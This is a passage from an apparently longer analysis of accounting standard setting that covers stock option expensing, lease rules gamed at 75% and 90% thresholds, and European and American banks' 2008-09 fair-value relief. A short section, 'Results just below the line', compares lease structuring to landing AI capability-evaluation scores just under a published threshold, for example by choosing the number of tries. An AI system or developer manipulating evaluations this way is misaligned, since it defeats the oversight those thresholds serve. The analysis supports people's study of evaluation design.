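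Opponents worried most about young companies. Bradley cited a survey by the Wyatt Company, a consultancy, which predicted that expensing would cut high-technology companies' reported earnings by almost 50% and other companies' by about 6%. The 6% estimate was fairly close for large companies. Standard & Poor's calculated that expensing would have lowered the average earnings of S&P 500 companies by 8.6% in 2003 and 7.4% in 2004. It could calculate this only because of the notes that the FASB had salvaged in 1995.

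It is unclear whether lower reported earnings would hurt anyone. Investors who read the notes to the financial statements already knew the cost of the options, and if the rest had missed it, start-ups had been raising money partly because investors overlooked a cost. Loan terms and bonuses can also depend on headline profit, but that is an odd reason to leave a cost out. Netflix, a young company that had listed its shares only in May 2002, announced in June 2003 that it would expense its options, and its finance chief expected no trouble raising capital. That was one executive's forecast, but nothing in the company's later history contradicts it.

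Companies granted fewer options after the 1990s, as opponents had predicted and Desai and colleagues discuss. But the fall began when share prices collapsed, well before the rule took effect, and APB 25 had given companies an artificial reason to prefer options to other kinds of pay. Microsoft stopped granting options in 2003 and gave employees shares instead. Peter Clapman of TIAA-CREF, a large pension investor, told CFO that if expensing ended option plans, they had never been "a particularly good form of compensation in the first place". Showing real harm would require evidence that start-ups hired worse people or raised less money because of the rule, and a drop in option grants is not evidence of either.

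## Lease accounting: numerical thresholds, avoidance and a partial reform

Companies that disliked the stock option rule skewed an estimate or moved a vesting date. Those that rented aircraft, shops and machinery could go further because they helped write the contracts covered by the lease accounting rule, and for thirty years many of them wrote those contracts to fit it. Standard setters then spent almost ten years on a replacement, and they got most leases onto the balance sheet only after conceding much of the detail.

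### The rule of 1976

An airline that borrows money to buy an aircraft reports the aircraft as an asset and the loan as a debt. An airline that rents the same aircraft for most of its working life has promised much the same payments, yet before 1976 it rarely had to report either. The FASB's standard of that year, SFAS 13, tried to separate leases that amount to a purchase from ordinary rentals. The lessee, the company that rents, had to put a lease on its balance sheet if the lease met any one of four tests:

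- ownership passes to the lessee by the end of the lease;
- the lessee may buy the asset at a bargain price;
- the lease lasts at least 75% of the asset's estimated economic life;
- the minimum payments have a present value (their worth today, after allowing for interest) of at least 90% of the asset's fair value.

A lease that met none of the four criteria was an operating lease. The lessee recorded the rent as an expense each year and disclosed future rent only in the notes to its financial statements.

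Suppose a company wants to lease a machine worth $100 million that will last ten years. A seven-year lease covers 70% of the machine's life, which is under the 75% threshold. At 8% interest, seven yearly payments of $17.3 million have a present value of $90.1 million, just over 90% of the machine's value, so the lease belongs on the balance sheet. If the two sides agree on $17.1 million instead, the present value is $89.0 million and the lease stays off. The company could also keep the original rent and argue for an interest rate of 8.5%, which lowers the present value to $88.6 million. Or it could make part of the rent depend on how much it uses the machine, since only minimum payments counted toward the test.

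If the company already has debt of $200 million and equity of $300 million, its reported ratio of debt to equity is 0.67. Counting the $89 million it has promised in rent as debt would raise the ratio to 0.96. A lender that capped the ratio at 0.8 in its loan agreement would see only the reported figure, which is well within the limit.

In June 2005 the staff of the SEC told Congress that leases clustered just short of the thresholds. They said few people would see much economic difference between 89% and 90%, while a one-month lease and a ten-year lease of the same building could look identical on the balance sheet. Lawyers, banks, accountants and other advisers helped companies get the result they wanted, and lease structuring had become "an industry unto itself". But the staff thought the rule would have a much better reputation if companies were still signing the kinds of lease that existed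 when the FASB wrote it.

The staff based their claim about clustering on their experience of reading company filings, not on measurement, because companies do not publish a percentage for each lease. Other evidence supports the claim. *Lobbying Behavior* (Comiran, 2014) cites a 1988 study by Imhoff and Thomas, who found that leases of the kind companies had to report declined after the rule came in.

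The staff estimated how much rent companies owed under leases kept off the balance sheet. They took the 100 largest listed companies and 100 others chosen at random, added up the rent due under operating leases that the companies could not cancel, and scaled the result up to about 10,100 companies. The total was roughly $1.25 trillion, more than 25 times the figure for leases on the balance sheet.

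This estimate is rough. Over $1 trillion of it comes from scaling up the 100 random companies, which owed only $10.5 billion between them, so one or two with unusually large leases could have changed the total a lot. The estimate also adds up future rent without discounting. The staff noted that at 8% interest, five equal yearly payments are worth about 80% of their sum and ten are worth about 67%. Discounting on that basis would put the missing debt somewhere between $840 billion and $1 trillion.

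### Whether the notes were enough

Companies already had to disclose this rent in the notes, so preparers asked why it needed to move onto the balance sheet. Research partly supported them. Of the studies that Comiran reviews, one found that markets treated the two kinds of lease the same when the leases were short and the information was reliable. Another found that investors adjusted for operating leases, but by less than for leases on the balance sheet.

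Rees and Buchanan (2016), two IASB staff members, made the opposite case in their presentation *The Leases Project*, using five retail chains that had collapsed. Circuit City, an American electronics retailer, had reported average debt of $50 million in the five years before its bankruptcy. Its operating leases were worth about $3.3 billion, or 66 times as much. At the British chain Woolworths, operating leases were 11 times reported debt. The staff picked chains that had failed, so the comparison cannot show that leases caused the failures. But Circuit City's balance sheet left out nearly everything the company owed its landlords.

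An investor panel that advises the IASB said that fuller notes might satisfy experts but would not help most investors, who need clear figures in the accounts themselves.

### Two drafts and 1,454 letters

The FASB and the IASB began a joint project on lease accounting in July 2006. Their discussion paper of March 2009 proposed one treatment for all leases. Lessees would report their right to use the rented item as an asset and their obligation to pay for it as a liability. The exposure draft of August 2010 applied this idea strictly. Lessees would count any renewal period they were more likely than not to use, and would estimate all variable payments, such as rent that rises with a shop's sales. The draft also proposed new rules for lessors, who rent the assets out.

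In May 2013, the boards retreated on several points in a second exposure draft. They left out rent linked to sales or use, set a higher bar for renewals and exempted leases that could not run beyond 12 months. They also split leases into two types. For most equipment, the lessee's expense would start high and fall; for most property, it would stay level. The IASB issued its standard, IFRS 16, in January 2016, and the FASB followed with ASC 842 a month later.

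Comiran collected 1,454 letters on the two exposure drafts. Companies and trade associations wrote more than three quarters of them (831 and 297 respectively). Among the non-financial companies Comiran studied, about half opposed the change, more than a quarter strongly opposed it, and about 20% were neutral. Yet more than a quarter said they favoured putting leases on the balance sheet. Comiran suspects that some of this support was boilerplate, but it could have been sincere. Over 60% objected to counting renewals and variable rent, and a finance director can accept the principle but dislike having to estimate sales eight years ahead.

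*Businesses voice stiff opposition to lease proposal* (Journal of Accountancy, 2013) gives the best-known count. Of 268 preparer letters on the second draft, 212 were decidedly negative, 25 gave substantial support and 31 took no clear side. Delta Air Lines recalled that David Tweedie, a former IASB chairman, had hoped to fly one day in an aircraft that was on an airline's balance sheet. Delta thought the draft would achieve this at too high a cost. Many others objected that the two-type model was too complicated, so the figure of 212 overstates the opposition to reporting leases at all.

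The FASB issued the draft by 4 votes to 3. Its investor committee opposed the draft and preferred fuller notes to the accounts, so it is hard to describe the dispute as companies against investors.

Investors seldom write comment letters, so staff from the IASB and FASB met with them. The boards' *Summary of Feedback on the 2013 ED* (2013) mentions about 45 meetings on lessee accounting with more than 260 investors and analysts. Most of those consulted thought that leases create debt-like liabilities, according to the IASB's *IFRS 16 Leases Project Summary and Feedback Statement* (2016). The boards would hardly have heard this view if they had relied on letters alone.

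### Why companies objected

Changing the accounts would not affect any company's rent, so the volume of protest needs explaining. Comiran compared 96 companies that wrote letters with 96 of similar size in the same industries that did not. The letter writers more often had loan agreements with limits on debt or interest cover. They also leased more than their circumstances would predict and faced a higher risk of lawsuits. But their accounts were no less reliable in other respects, so Comiran found little sign that they were protesting so they could keep misleading investors.

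Comiran and Graham (2016), in *Comment letter activity*, conclude that companies worried about the cost of new software, higher audit fees and renegotiated loans. They add that accounting managers wanted to avoid the extra work. The evidence for the managers' motive is indirect. Nobody can directly observe a manager's reluctance, so Comiran's dissertation had to use proxies such as the chief executive's age and who signed the letter.

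Only about 2% of the letters put a number on companies' costs. These estimates averaged less than 1.5% of a year's net income, and none exceeded 3.5%. The companies that gave figures may not be typical, but one would expect those with high estimates to have been the most eager to share them.

### The forecast of 3.3 million lost jobs

Chang & Adams Consulting's *The Economic Impact of the Current IASB and FASB Exposure Draft* (2012) gave a much larger number, predicting that the change would destroy between 190,000 and 3.3 million American jobs. The US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Realtors and several other property groups commissioned it.

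The study covers only property leases, which it projected would add $1.1 trillion to reported liabilities. In its best case, companies and markets "get used to" the higher debt ratios and nobody cuts spending, but lenders charge 1.24 percentage points more, which costs companies $10.2 billion a year. The study multiplies this by 2.594, its estimate of how much output a dollar of demand supports across the economy, and adds a small loss for property to reach $27.5 billion of lost GDP. In the worst case, companies cut their spending by $173.9 billion a year to bring their debt ratios back down, so lenders charge nothing extra. The same multiplier and a larger loss for property bring the lost GDP to $478.6 billion, and a separate multiplier for jobs gives the 3.3 million lost jobs.

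The best case contradicts itself, since markets that had got used to the new ratios would have no reason to charge more interest. The multiplier also treats the extra interest, and the debt that companies repay in the worst case, as money that disappears, although lenders can spend it or lend it again. Comiran objects that the study assumes companies would give up investments rather than renegotiate a loan.

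The argument has a reasonable basis, because any lenders who had overlooked leases in the notes would charge companies that lease heavily more after the change. But those lenders had been charging too little before, and one purpose of accounts is to help lenders price loans properly.

The leasing industry had as much reason to fear the reform as the property industry, but it forecast far smaller job losses. ELFA's *Lease Accounting Proposal Threatens Widespread Negative Impact on U.S. Economy* (2011), a press release from the equipment lessors' association, put the loss at 60,000 jobs by 2016. The property groups' worst case, published two months later, was 55 times as high.

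The larger number reached Congress. Sherman (2013), in *Letter to Financial Accounting Standards Board*, quoted both ends of the range to the boards. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat and qualified accountant, had defended the FASB's independence for years. He warned that this defence would seem "impractical, even delusional" if the FASB adopted the draft. He and sixty other House members had signed a letter the year before.

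Sherman had a better argument about loan agreements. Large companies often negotiate a clause that shields their loans from changes in accounting rules, but a small business signs the agreement its bank drafts, so it could be in breach the day the standard takes effect. Sherman also predicted that companies would sign shorter leases and shift from fixed to variable rent.

### Which changes were concessions

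Trade associations had made more specific requests. *TCH Urges FSB, IASB to Reconsider Lease Accounting Proposal*, from The Clearing House, a bank association, reports that a joint letter in 2012 requested a second draft and an economic impact study. The letter also urged the boards to reconsider how they spread lease costs over time and how they treated short leases, renewals and variable rents. By 2016 the boards had moved toward preparers on all these accounting points, at least in the United States.

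| Item | 2010 draft | 2016 standards |
|---|---|---|
| Leases on the lessee's balance sheet | All | Nearly all over 12 months |
| Renewal periods | Counted if more likely than not | Counted only if "reasonably certain" |
| Rent linked to sales or use | Estimated and counted | Left out |
| Leases of 12 months or less | Counted, with simpler measurement | Exempt |
| Low-value assets, such as laptops | Counted | Exempt under IFRS 16 |
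| Expense over time | Falls as the lease ages | Falls under IFRS 16; usually level for former operating leases in the US |
| Lessors | New rules | Old rules largely kept |

Suppose a retailer rents a shop for a fixed $100,000 a year for five years, with an option to renew for five more that it will probably use. It also expects to pay $20,000 a year in rent linked to sales. At a 5% discount rate, the retailer would have reported a liability of about $927,000 under the 2010 draft, but it reports about $433,000 under the 2016 standards, as long as it is not reasonably certain to renew.

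The change on renewals was mostly a sound correction, because a retailer that can leave after five years does not owe rent for the next five. The 2010 test also had its own numerical threshold, so raising the estimated chance of renewal from 49% to 51% would have increased the liability by nearly 80%.

Leaving out sales-linked rent looks more like a concession, because a company could now shrink its liability by moving rent from fixed to variable payments. Preparers had a respectable argument that a shop that sells nothing owes none of this rent, but a retailer that intends to stay open is going to pay it. A rule that counted a cautious share of the expected rent would have taken more work to apply but been harder to avoid.

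Exempting laptops saved a lot of work while hiding very little. The exemption for short leases is also sensible, although the boards widened it late in the project. A 12-month lease with renewal options now qualifies unless the lessee is reasonably certain to stay longer, which gives companies a reason to write leases that way. Preparers were right about lessor accounting. Most analysts had never felt the need to adjust lessors' accounts, so the boards were about to change rules that few people thought needed changing.

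The American expense pattern is the clearest concession. Under IFRS 16, the shop's lease costs about $108,000 in the first year and $91,000 in the last, because the interest shrinks as the retailer pays off the liability. An American retailer with the same lease reports a single expense of $100,000 every year, with no interest shown. Most investors whom the IASB consulted wanted to see the interest, according to IASB staff, who were defending their own board's choice. Some investors do regard property leases as plain rent, but Comiran cites research that found no evidence that the level expense works better.

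American companies therefore still sort their leases into two kinds, and official guidance still gives 75% and 90% as thresholds for one reasonable way to do it. The classification matters much less now, because the company's ratio of debt to equity rises to about 0.96 whether the lease in the first example comes to 89 or 90. American companies must also show the two kinds of lease liability on separate lines, which makes it easier for a bank to leave one of them out of a loan limit, as Sherman's small businesses would want.

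Preparers thus failed to stop the main change, although they were more united than they had been over stock options in 2004. The boards had the support of SEC staff, who had asked for the reform, and of regulators and accounting firms, which generally favoured putting leases on the balance sheet. In 1993, by contrast, the largest audit firms had sided with their clients. Preparers did best on technical details, as Stigler's reasoning would predict, but they also knew most about those details, so their success is weak evidence of capture.

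### What the IASB heard after the rule took effect

IFRS 16 took effect in January 2019, and in June 2025 the IASB asked for views on how it was working. According to the IASB staff paper *Overall assessment of IFRS 16 and finalising decisions in this PIR* (2026), most respondents who gave an overall view were positive, including most of the accounting firms and many investors, but many companies that prepare accounts remained hostile. Some respondents wanted to extend the exemption for short leases from 12 months to five years, which would take the shop in the example off the balance sheet again.

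The preparers were right that the standard would be expensive to run. Many respondents said that the continuing costs were higher than the IASB had expected, especially for choosing interest rates and recalculating liabilities after small changes to a lease. XRB (2025), New Zealand's standard setter, heard from many companies that this work took the equivalent of several months of full-time work a year. It also reported that most banks and analysts there still undo the new figures, although the standard was meant to spare readers such adjustments, and that loan limits still use the old measures. This suggests that lenders can cope with a change in accounting rules without calling in their loans.

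EFRAG (2025), which advises the European Commission on accounting, was more favourable. It thought greater transparency might even have lowered companies' cost of capital, the opposite of what the property groups had forecast. But some retailers told it that most of their leases were off the balance sheet because the rent was variable, which is the result Sherman predicted. EFRAG says variable payments are becoming more common as the leasing market moves toward service contracts, so avoidance may not be the main cause.

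One credit-rating agency told the IASB it saw signs that companies were using more variable rent, while another saw much less structuring than under the old rules. The IASB's staff concluded that the problem was not widespread. They reasoned that few companies would sign a short or variable lease just to improve their accounts, because owners charge more for one, and noted that only a few respondents had complained. The first argument is somewhat persuasive, but the second is weak, because companies that benefit from a gap in the rules are unlikely to complain about it.

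The IASB's *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 16 Leases* records that on 21 July 2026 all 12 board members agreed that the standard was "overall working as intended". They also decided to look for cheaper ways to set interest rates and update liabilities. The board planned to publish its full response to the feedback in the last quarter of the year (IASB, 2026). The verdict is generous on costs. A standard passes this kind of review if its costs are not "significantly greater" than expected, but many of those who complained about costs had said that they were significantly greater.

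The American standard got a similar reception. *FASB Issues Post-Implementation Review Report for Its Leases Standard* (Garwood, 2025) reports that the FASB found the standard gave investors better information, but that producing it was an unexpectedly heavy burden for companies.

### Results just below the line

Anyone who publishes a capability threshold for AI models should expect results just below it. One extra try per task can move a result across the threshold. If the threshold is 50% and a model has a 12% chance on each independent try, it scores 47% with five tries and 54% with six. A developer can defend either number of tries, just as a lessee could defend an interest rate of 8% or 8.5%. Staying below the threshold is easier for the developer in one respect, because the lessee often had to change the contract itself, while the developer can leave the model unchanged.

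Moving the lease threshold from 90% to 80% would probably have produced many leases at 79%. The 2016 standards worked better because companies no longer gained much by landing just short of a threshold. Clustering just below a threshold is also harder to detect in AI. SEC staff could recognise a pattern because they had read thousands of company filings, but only a few developers build frontier models. A single score of 47%, just short of a threshold, could easily be honest, and there may never be enough such scores to reveal a pattern.

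## Bank asset values: rules relaxed within weeks in 2008 and 2009

The lease reform took almost ten years, but during the financial crisis the IASB and the FASB each changed a rule on bank assets within days or weeks. Politicians had threatened to act if the boards did not. Banks held securities whose prices had collapsed and wanted to stop reporting the full losses.

### What a fall in price does to a bank

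Suppose a bank owns $900 million of loans and a bond that it bought for $100 million. It owes $920 million, mostly to depositors, so its capital is $80 million, or 8% of its assets. The international minimum at the time was also 8%, although regulators weighted assets by risk, which this example ignores. The bond's price then falls to $70 million, but the borrower keeps making the payments.

Under fair-value accounting, often called mark-to-market, the bank reports the bond at the price it could get today. Its capital drops to $50 million, or 5.2% of its assets. It can raise $30 million from new shareholders, who are hard to find in a crisis, or sell $345 million of assets, because $50 million of capital allows it to hold only $625 million. If many banks sell at once, prices fall further and they all report new losses.

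The category in which the bank holds the bond determines whether the bank must report the fall. The table assumes that the bank expects the price to recover and so does not judge the bond to be impaired.

| Category | Bond on the balance sheet | Taken off profit | Taken off equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | $70 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Available for sale | $70 million | Nothing | $30 million |
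| Held to maturity, or loans | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Bank regulators start from these figures when they measure capital, but many regulators disregard some price changes on assets available for sale.

### The IASB's amendment of October 2008

The IASB's rules gave banks little room to move an asset out of fair value once they had classified it. American rules allowed such moves in rare circumstances, and EU governments complained that the difference put European banks at a disadvantage. *Fair Value Reclassifications of Financial Assets during the Financial Crisis* (Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske, 2012) reports that the lobbying ended with the European Commission threatening to amend the standard on its own.

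Compliance Week's *IASB's Relaxed Fair Value Rules Relieve EU Banks* reports that the IASB voted to suspend its due process. The board issued the amendment on 13 October 2008 without an exposure draft or public comments. Its chairman, David Tweedie, said in the IASB's press release (2008) that the response was "consistent with the request made by European leaders and finance ministers". Two days later, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1004/2008* (2008) made the amendment EU law.

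Banks could also backdate a reclassification to 1 July if they made it before 1 November, according to IAS Plus' *Revised IAS 39 reclassification amendments* (2008). Suppose the bond in the example was a trading asset worth $100 million on 1 July and $70 million at the end of September. In late October the managers could reclassify it as of 1 July, which would remove the $30 million loss from the third-quarter accounts. If another bond had risen over the same period, they could keep it as a trading asset and report the gain.

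The IASB presented the amendment as bringing its rules into line with American ones, but the amendment was more generous than the American rules. American banks could not back-date a move, and they had to recognise impairments under stricter rules afterwards. Bischof and colleagues found that only six of more than 600 American banks used their version of the option during the crisis. Because the IASB wrote the amendment itself, it was able to require banks to disclose what they had moved and what they would otherwise have reported, so that readers could undo the effect.

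The concession did not satisfy the Commission, which sent the IASB a list of further changes it wanted before the year-end accounts, according to Forvis Mazars' *IFRS newsletter* (2008). Commissioner Charlie McCreevy warned that progress towards global standards would be "called into question" unless the board responded quickly. An IASB member replied that the board had to respect due process this time (The Accountant's *IFRS users could have a new financial instruments classification*).

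### Which banks used the option

Many banks used the relief. Fiechter (2011), in *Reclassification of Financial Assets under IAS 39*, examined 219 European banks and found that about a third had used the option extensively. The average amount moved was 3.9% of total assets but 131% of book equity, so a further 10% fall in the price of such assets would have reduced a typical user's equity by about 13%. European securities regulators examined 100 large financial companies and found that 61% had used the option (IAS Plus, *CESR's report on reclassification of financial instruments*, 2009).

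Bischof and colleagues followed 302 listed banks in 39 countries, 124 of which reclassified assets in 2008. Reclassifying raised these banks' combined profits by €22.7 billion. In the final version of their study, *Asset Reclassifications and Bank Recapitalization During the Financial Crisis*, they estimate that it also raised regulatory capital by €19.1 billion. Government support added €107.8 billion, more than five times as much. Among the banks that gained capital from reclassifying, the median increase in the capital ratio was less than a tenth of a percentage point, but a few banks gained more than a full point.

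Banks with little capital to spare used the option most. Banks with an above-median cushion over the legal minimum were about 20 percentage points less likely to reclassify. A weak bank might also have wanted to improve its profits, so the researchers looked for a way to separate that motive from the wish to protect capital. In some countries, regulators disregarded at least part of the price changes on assets available for sale, so moving those assets did less for a bank's capital. Among banks that used the option, those in such countries were 17 to 26 points less likely to move these assets, depending on the sample, which is good evidence that capital was a motive. Members of the Institute of International Finance, a bankers' association that had led the lobbying for the option, were about 16 points more likely to use it.

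In 2009, new reclassifications added only €0.5 billion of capital. The researchers think this was because banks could no longer choose with hindsight, although markets also recovered that year, so banks had fewer losses to avoid.

The disclosure requirement worked less well than the IASB had hoped, because only 42 of the 124 banks fully complied. To see whether investors cared, the researchers examined the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a share. Dealers widen it when they fear that other traders know more than they do. After the reclassifications, spreads rose by nearly 60% at banks that had gained a lot of capital and disclosed too little, relative to banks that had not reclassified. Spreads did not rise significantly at banks that made all the required disclosures. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers cautioned that missing disclosures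 may not explain the whole increase, since banks that omit them may be opaque in other ways.

### Three weeks in Washington

American banks wanted relief too. In October 2008 Congress ordered the SEC to study fair-value accounting. The SEC's staff advised against suspending it but recommended more guidance on valuing assets that few people were trading, and a review of the impairment rules.

On 12 March 2009 a House subcommittee questioned Robert Herz, the FASB's chairman. The transcript, *Mark-to-Market Accounting* (House Committee on Financial Services, 2009), shows members of both parties demanding immediate action. Barney Frank, who had defended the board over stock options, told Herz that the FASB could not be "the SLOWSB". Herz first offered to publish a proposal by early April and then take comments. Paul Kanjorski, the subcommittee's chairman, replied that three bills were pending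 and guaranteed that one would be law before then. One bill before the House would have created a federal board to oversee accounting standards. Gary Ackerman of New York kept asking whether the board would finish in three weeks, until Herz said yes. When Herz later said he had only one of the board's five votes, Tom Price of Georgia asked whether they needed to bring in the other four members.

The FASB proposed its changes on 17 March, according to Mondaq's *New FASB Staff Positions on Financial Instrument Valuation and Impairment*. It voted on 2 April, three weeks after the hearing (Financial Executives International, *FASB Votes To Issue Final Guidance On Fair Value, OTTI, Disclosures*, 2009).

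Even this short consultation changed the final rule. The draft on inactive markets would have required companies to presume that every trade in such a market was distressed unless they had proof otherwise, letting them ignore most of the recent prices. The board removed that presumption from the final version, as Deloitte (2009) noted. It also required companies to disclose fair values every quarter instead of once a year.

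Banks gained more from the change to the impairment rules. Previously, a bank that judged a bond's fall in price to be more than temporary had to deduct the whole fall from profit. Under FASB's *Recognition and Presentation of Other-Than-Temporary Impairments* (2009), a bank that does not plan to sell the bond, and probably will not have to, deducts only the credit loss, the part of the fall that reflects payments it no longer expects to receive. The bank records the rest in "other comprehensive income", outside profit. If the bank in the example expects missed payments to cost it $5 million, it deducts $5 million from profit instead of $30 million.

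A bond available for sale still appears on the balance sheet at $70 million, and the bank has to show the full impairment next to the part it leaves out of profit. Investors therefore lost less information than they did in Europe. But American bank regulators mostly disregarded temporary price changes when measuring capital, so cutting the reported loss by $25 million also raised the bank's regulatory capital.

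Two of the board's five members voted against the impairment change. Marc Siegel expected companies to recognise fewer impairments, and Thomas Linsmeier accused the majority of changing accounting rules to solve a bank capital problem that regulators should have handled (Treasury & Risk's *Fair Value Twist* (2009)).

*Congress Helped Banks Defang Key Rule*, a June 2009 Wall Street Journal report by Pulliam and McGinty, traced the hearing to a lobbying campaign. According to ProPublica's summary of the report, *Big Contribs to Congress Paid Off for Banks*, 31 financial firms and trade groups spent $27.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2009 and directed $286,000 in campaign contributions to members of a key committee. The $27.6 million covers "the rule and other issues", so it is an upper limit on what they spent on accounting. The legislators denied that the contributions had influenced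 them.

It is hard to say how much the campaign changed the content of the guidance, because the SEC's staff had already asked for work on both topics and had written that separating credit losses from other losses could help investors. The hearing's effect on the timing is much clearer, since Herz gave up his own timetable during the session.

### Were the market prices wrong?

Kanjorski's best example was the Federal Home Loan Bank of Atlanta. It forecast a loss of $44,000 on three mortgage securities, starting in about 15 years, but had to report a loss of $87.3 million because their market prices had collapsed. If the forecast was right, the reported loss was nearly 2,000 times too large. But the bank made the forecast itself, during a housing crash, and buyers may have been paying less partly because they doubted such forecasts.

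Herz told the subcommittee that the rule had never required companies to use fire-sale prices. In an inactive market they could estimate a value from expected payments, but in practice many were using the price of the last trade. This supports the banks' complaint that the reported values were sometimes too low, but it suggests that companies needed clearer guidance more than a new rule.

Conrad Hewitt, a former chief accountant of the SEC, was more sceptical. He recalled two visitors who complained of having to value securities at 50 cents on the dollar when they believed the true value was 80 or 90. He asked whether many buyers had come forward at 50 cents, and they said there were none. He replied that perhaps the securities were worth less than 50 (Columbia Journalism Review). The lack of buyers is a reason to doubt that 50 cents was obviously a bargain, but in a panic even people who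 recognise a bargain may be unable to borrow the money to buy it.

The evidence on forced sales is also incomplete. The SEC's staff found that fair-value accounting did not appear to have played a meaningful role in the bank failures of 2008, which they attributed mainly to growing credit losses and doubts about asset quality. Most bank loans were not carried at fair value. This is strong evidence against the claim that the accounting caused banks to fail. It is weaker evidence on whether forced sales depressed prices across the market, because a bank can make forced sales without failing.

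Some of the reclassified assets did not recover, as they should have if panic alone had caused the low prices of 2008. The CFA Institute (2013), an association of investment professionals, calculated that reclassification let Commerzbank, a German bank, avoid reporting losses equal to 17% of its equity in 2011. At two Greek banks, the write-downs would have been 52% and 62% of the reclassified assets. These losses show how long a bank could leave a loss out of its accounts, but they do not prove that the 2008 prices were right, because Europe had a new debt crisis by then.

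Banks that had gained capital by reclassifying also did worse in later years. In the EU's 2011 stress test, which simulated a recession, their average capital ratio fell to 6.7% in 2012, compared with 8.3% for the other banks in the sample. Weak banks were the most likely to reclassify, so the relief may not have harmed them, but it evidently did not fix their weakness.

### Why the procedures gave way

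Both boards were independent and had published procedures, but both gave way when an outside authority threatened to override them and left them little time. The FASB had faced a similar threat in 1994 but held out for well over a year. The IASB had less protection because the Monitoring Board of public authorities that now backs it did not exist until 2009. The SEC, which had supported the FASB over stock options in 2004, this time added to the pressure. Its acting chief accountant told the hearing that he expected action within weeks and that his staff would help the SEC step in if none came.

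The American banks got the rule relaxed despite organised opposition. According to The Nation's *Bankers' Paradise*, they overcame the Treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, and institutional investors who controlled more than $3 trillion. This overstates the opposition a little, since Bernanke opposed a suspension but had called for a review of the rules that same week. Even so, the banks' success counts against the prediction, based on Olson's reasoning, that the parties being measured will struggle against opponents with money and expertise. The investors had about two weeks to respond to the FASB's drafts, and in Europe there was no draft. A comment period protects investors only if the board can refuse to shorten or skip it.

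Bank regulators could have given banks relief without any change to the accounts. Frank asked Kevin Bailey, an official at the agency that supervises national banks, whether the agency had discretion over how to treat a bank whose capital fell because of market prices. Bailey said it did, and Frank promised to remove any legal obstacle. Regulators could have let the bank in the example operate with 5.2% capital for a while and left the $30 million loss visible to investors. They would then have had to defend their leniency in public. Similarly, a government that badly wants an AI model released can either openly allow the release despite a failed safety test or press the tester to move the threshold.

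## How accounting standard setters are governed, and what the record says about each safeguard

The IASB and the FASB gave in to outside pressure over bank assets within weeks, although their founders had designed both boards to resist it. Much of that design was a response to failures at earlier boards, and later disputes have tested most of it.

### The part-time boards and the investment tax credit

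From 1939 to 1973, the American accountants' institute wrote accounting rules through two bodies, the Committee on Accounting Procedure and, from 1959, the Accounting Principles Board (APB). *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting* (Zeff, 2021) contrasts these part-time boards and their small staffs with the full-time FASB that followed. Members of the part-time boards kept their regular jobs, and the many who worked at audit firms voted on rules that their firms' clients would have to follow.

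The APB started badly. In early 1962 it rejected the recommendations of a study it had commissioned on broad accounting principles, according to Zeff (2007), *SEC preempts the Accounting Principles Board in 1965*. Later that year Congress passed the Kennedy administration's investment tax credit, which cut a company's income tax by a percentage of what it spent on new equipment. With a 7% credit, a company that bought a $1 million machine with a ten-year life could add the whole $70,000 to its first year's profit, or treat the credit as a discount on the machine and add $7,000 a year for ten years.

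The APB chose the slower method in December 1962, and the SEC Historical Society's *Investment Credit Fiasco* recounts the dispute that followed. Four of the board members from the eight largest audit firms dissented, and three announced that their firms would not follow the rule. Companies and government officials complained that it would weaken the incentive to invest. In January 1963 the SEC said it would accept either method, so the rule no longer bound anyone, and the APB conceded in 1964. One member, Leonard Spacek, dissented, writing that the board had approved "accounting of the type that precipitated the 1929 financial crisis". The APB tried again in 1967 and 1971, but Congress then passed a law that let each company choose its own method.

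The critics' argument had some merit, since the government wanted companies to invest and managers care about reported profit. But a company saved the same tax in the same year whichever method it used.

### The design of 1973 and its international counterpart

In 1972 a committee under Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, recommended a new structure, and the FASB opened the following year. It had seven paid, full-time members who had to leave their former employers. A separate body, the Financial Accounting Foundation, raised the money and chose the members, but its trustees had to stay out of technical decisions.

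The accounting profession kept considerable control at first. The accountants' institute selected the trustees, at least five of the seven members had to be certified accountants, and the big audit firms paid most of the costs (Accounting Today's *FASB Finally Finds Freedom at 40*). Leonard Savoie, who ran the institute, worried that the new board would have "responsibility without authority" and might become subservient to the SEC, according to *The explosion of accounting standards*.

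Professional bodies set up the International Accounting Standards Committee in London in 1973. The law professor Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, calls it "a club" for its first 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) replaced it, with full-time members who gave up their firms and drew salaries from a foundation. A Monitoring Board of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, followed in 2009. It can veto the choice of the foundation's trustees, who then choose the IASB's members, though Gadinis describes the veto as covering who sits on the IASB itself.

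### Members who leave their old jobs

Unlike a partner on loan from an audit firm, who has to think about going back, FASB members have no job to return to. The current rules also cover their savings. Lugo reports in *FASB Chair Hopefuls Face a Conflicts Test Tougher Than Congress* that finalists for the post of chair in 2026 might have to list everything they owned and sell shares in individual companies before starting. The chair serves one seven-year term, so never has to seek reappointment. The IASB is less strict and mostly relies on members to disclose conflicts and step aside.

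The stock option fight was a fair test of this safeguard. Over the FASB's first 35 years, an average of about 40% of its members came from audit firms. In 1993 all six of the largest firms opposed expensing stock options, and the board published its draft rule anyway. In 1962, standard setters who were still partners in their firms had announced that those firms would ignore a rule they opposed. Members who had left their firms were evidently freer to disagree with them, although the board gave way to Congress 18 months after publishing the draft.

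But people keep the outlook they acquired in an earlier career. In *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, Allen and Ramanna (2013) examined whether members' backgrounds affected what the FASB proposed. They collected 149 exposure drafts from 1973 to 2007 and biographies of all 39 board members and 41 SEC commissioners who served in those years. They judged the drafts by relevance, meaning how much a number helps investors decide, and reliability, meaning roughly how far others can trust and check it. An estimate of what a factory would sell for today may be more relevant than its original price but less reliable.

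To avoid relying on their own opinion of each draft, the researchers used 908 comment letters from the largest audit firms. They scored each letter from 0 to 1 by how early the firm warned of less reliable accounts. A 1,000-word letter with its first warning at word 100 scores 0.9, and a letter with no warning scores 0. The average score was 0.07.

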